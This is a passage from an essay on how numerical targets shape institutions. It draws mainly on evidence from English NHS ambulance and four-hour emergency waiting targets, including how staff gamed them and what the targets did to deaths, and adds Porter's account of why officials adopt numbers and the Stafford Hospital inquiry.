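Nguyen would like people to have more control over how others evaluate them. His university defined "student success" as a weighted average of how many students graduated and how fast, which left out almost everything he was trying to teach. Few people would object if philosophers chose a better measure for philosophy. But a hospital that chose its own measures might choose ones that made it look good, and its patients usually can't go elsewhere.

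### Waiting times that fell

The same ambulance target applied throughout the United Kingdom, which allows a rough comparison. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that only England met it. Only England had made the target part of a public rating that could damage a service's reputation. Services in the other countries missed it by so much that the English system would have publicly reported them as failing. Some of England's success was false because times had been altered, but changing nine minutes to eight can't account for a gap that large.

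Waits for planned operations also fell. By 2003 hardly anyone in England was waiting more than a year, while thousands of people in Wales still were. Bevan defends the ratings in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, arguing that they replaced a system that rewarded failure, since a hospital with long waits could expect extra money to shorten them. The health economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland in 2010 and found that the targets had shortened waits without diverting effort from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health. This is good evidence that targets do not always lead hospitals to neglect other care.

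From 2004 English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target was lowered to 95 per cent in 2010. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had waited too long, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. One medical student said that staff knew patients by how long they had been there, and that after three hours a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree". A nurse remembered that before the target she would leave at eight in the evening and find some of the same patients still there in the morning.

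In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found a very large spike in departures at four hours, much like the one in the ambulance figures. The target covered all of England at once, which left no untreated group for comparison, so they used the pattern of waits well away from four hours to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. They then estimated how the patients' treatment and survival would have differed.

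| Effect on patients the target affected | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time in the emergency department | 21 minutes shorter (8 per cent) |
| Government payments for inpatient care | About 5 per cent higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14 per cent lower |
| Deaths within a year | 3 per cent lower |

The one-year figure is smaller mainly because many more patients had died from all causes by then, so the lives saved were a smaller share of the total. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that around 15,000 deaths were avoided in 2012–13 alone, at a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, NICE's usual range for new drugs at the time.

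Doctors distorted some decisions to meet the target. They admitted more patients, and many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to end the recorded wait, since these patients received little further treatment. Gruber and colleagues think that faster care, not the extra admissions, saved lives. Across patients of differing severity, the target shortened waits by different amounts but changed admissions about equally, and the fall in deaths varied. Across different levels of ward crowding, the target changed admissions by different amounts but waits about equally, and the fall in deaths hardly varied. This suggests that shorter waits reduced deaths, but very sick patients have more to gain from any improvement in care, so severity may matter for reasons other than waiting.

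The estimates also assume that doctors did not choose whom to hurry through based on factors missing from the records. Other evidence is mixed. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million English patients. It linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed, but it was observational. Australia introduced a four-hour rule from 2009, and Open Forum reports that research on 16 hospitals there found less crowding but no clear effect on deaths.

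The two similar spikes had partly different causes. Ambulance staff could alter a recorded time afterwards, whereas many emergency patients really did leave sooner. Long waits are bad in themselves, so a hospital that cuts them does patients some good even if it is only trying to avoid a fine. A law school that raises its students' average test score by rejecting lower-scoring applicants does not teach its students more law by doing so.

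### Why officials adopt numbers

The American historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to fixed rules and figures when other people do not trust their judgement. He thought the pressure to do so came mostly from outside, rather than from the success of numbers in physics. A number leaves out whatever only a local expert would understand, so a stranger can read it and use it to challenge the expert.

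One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies accused it of wasting money or favouring powerful congressmen, and from the 1930s it developed increasingly strict rules for calculating whether a project was worth its cost. French state engineers made similar calculations but had much higher standing, and could use them with more discretion. British actuaries, who set the price of life insurance, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed rule could replace their judgement, and they largely kept their freedom.

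Porter's thesis explains why star ratings appeared when they did. British governments had long left hospitals to doctors and managers, and by the 1990s voters no longer believed that long waits were unavoidable. But the thesis doesn't show whether officials deserve distrust. Some of the Corps's critics were right about its dams, and some of the actuaries may have been protecting their fees.

### When a score protects the public

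The Tripos ranking protected people the dons might have overlooked. Cambridge did not give women degrees until 1948, but it let them sit the examination and announced their places separately. In 1890 Philippa Fawcett was placed "above the Senior Wrangler", well ahead of every man. A committee of Fellows choosing the year's best mathematician would probably not have picked her. Hardy could have accepted this and still said that the examination tested the wrong kind of mathematics.

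A score is most useful to the public when insiders have reason to favour themselves or their friends and outsiders can check the figure. It does the most damage when a practice has several aims and the score covers only one, because people who know about the other aims have no way to get them considered. Both are true of emergency care, where a patient can time her own wait but can't easily tell whether the doctor missed something.

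Meeting a target is weak evidence that a hospital is doing well. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood list four possible explanations for a met target. All may be well, or the hospital may have neglected what nobody measured, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or misreported its results. They also distinguish "dials", such as waiting times, which officials can read directly, from "tin openers", such as death rates, which need investigation. A high death rate may have an innocent explanation, like sicker patients.

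Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, shows how important direct inspection can be. A public inquiry reported in 2013 that its managers had concentrated on waiting targets and finances at the expense of acceptable care. Some patients had gone without food, water or washing, and receptionists had assessed people arriving at the emergency department. When the hospital's death rate looked high in 2007, managers blamed errors in the records. The regulator sent investigators anyway, and they learned what had gone wrong by visiting the wards and talking to staff and patients' families.
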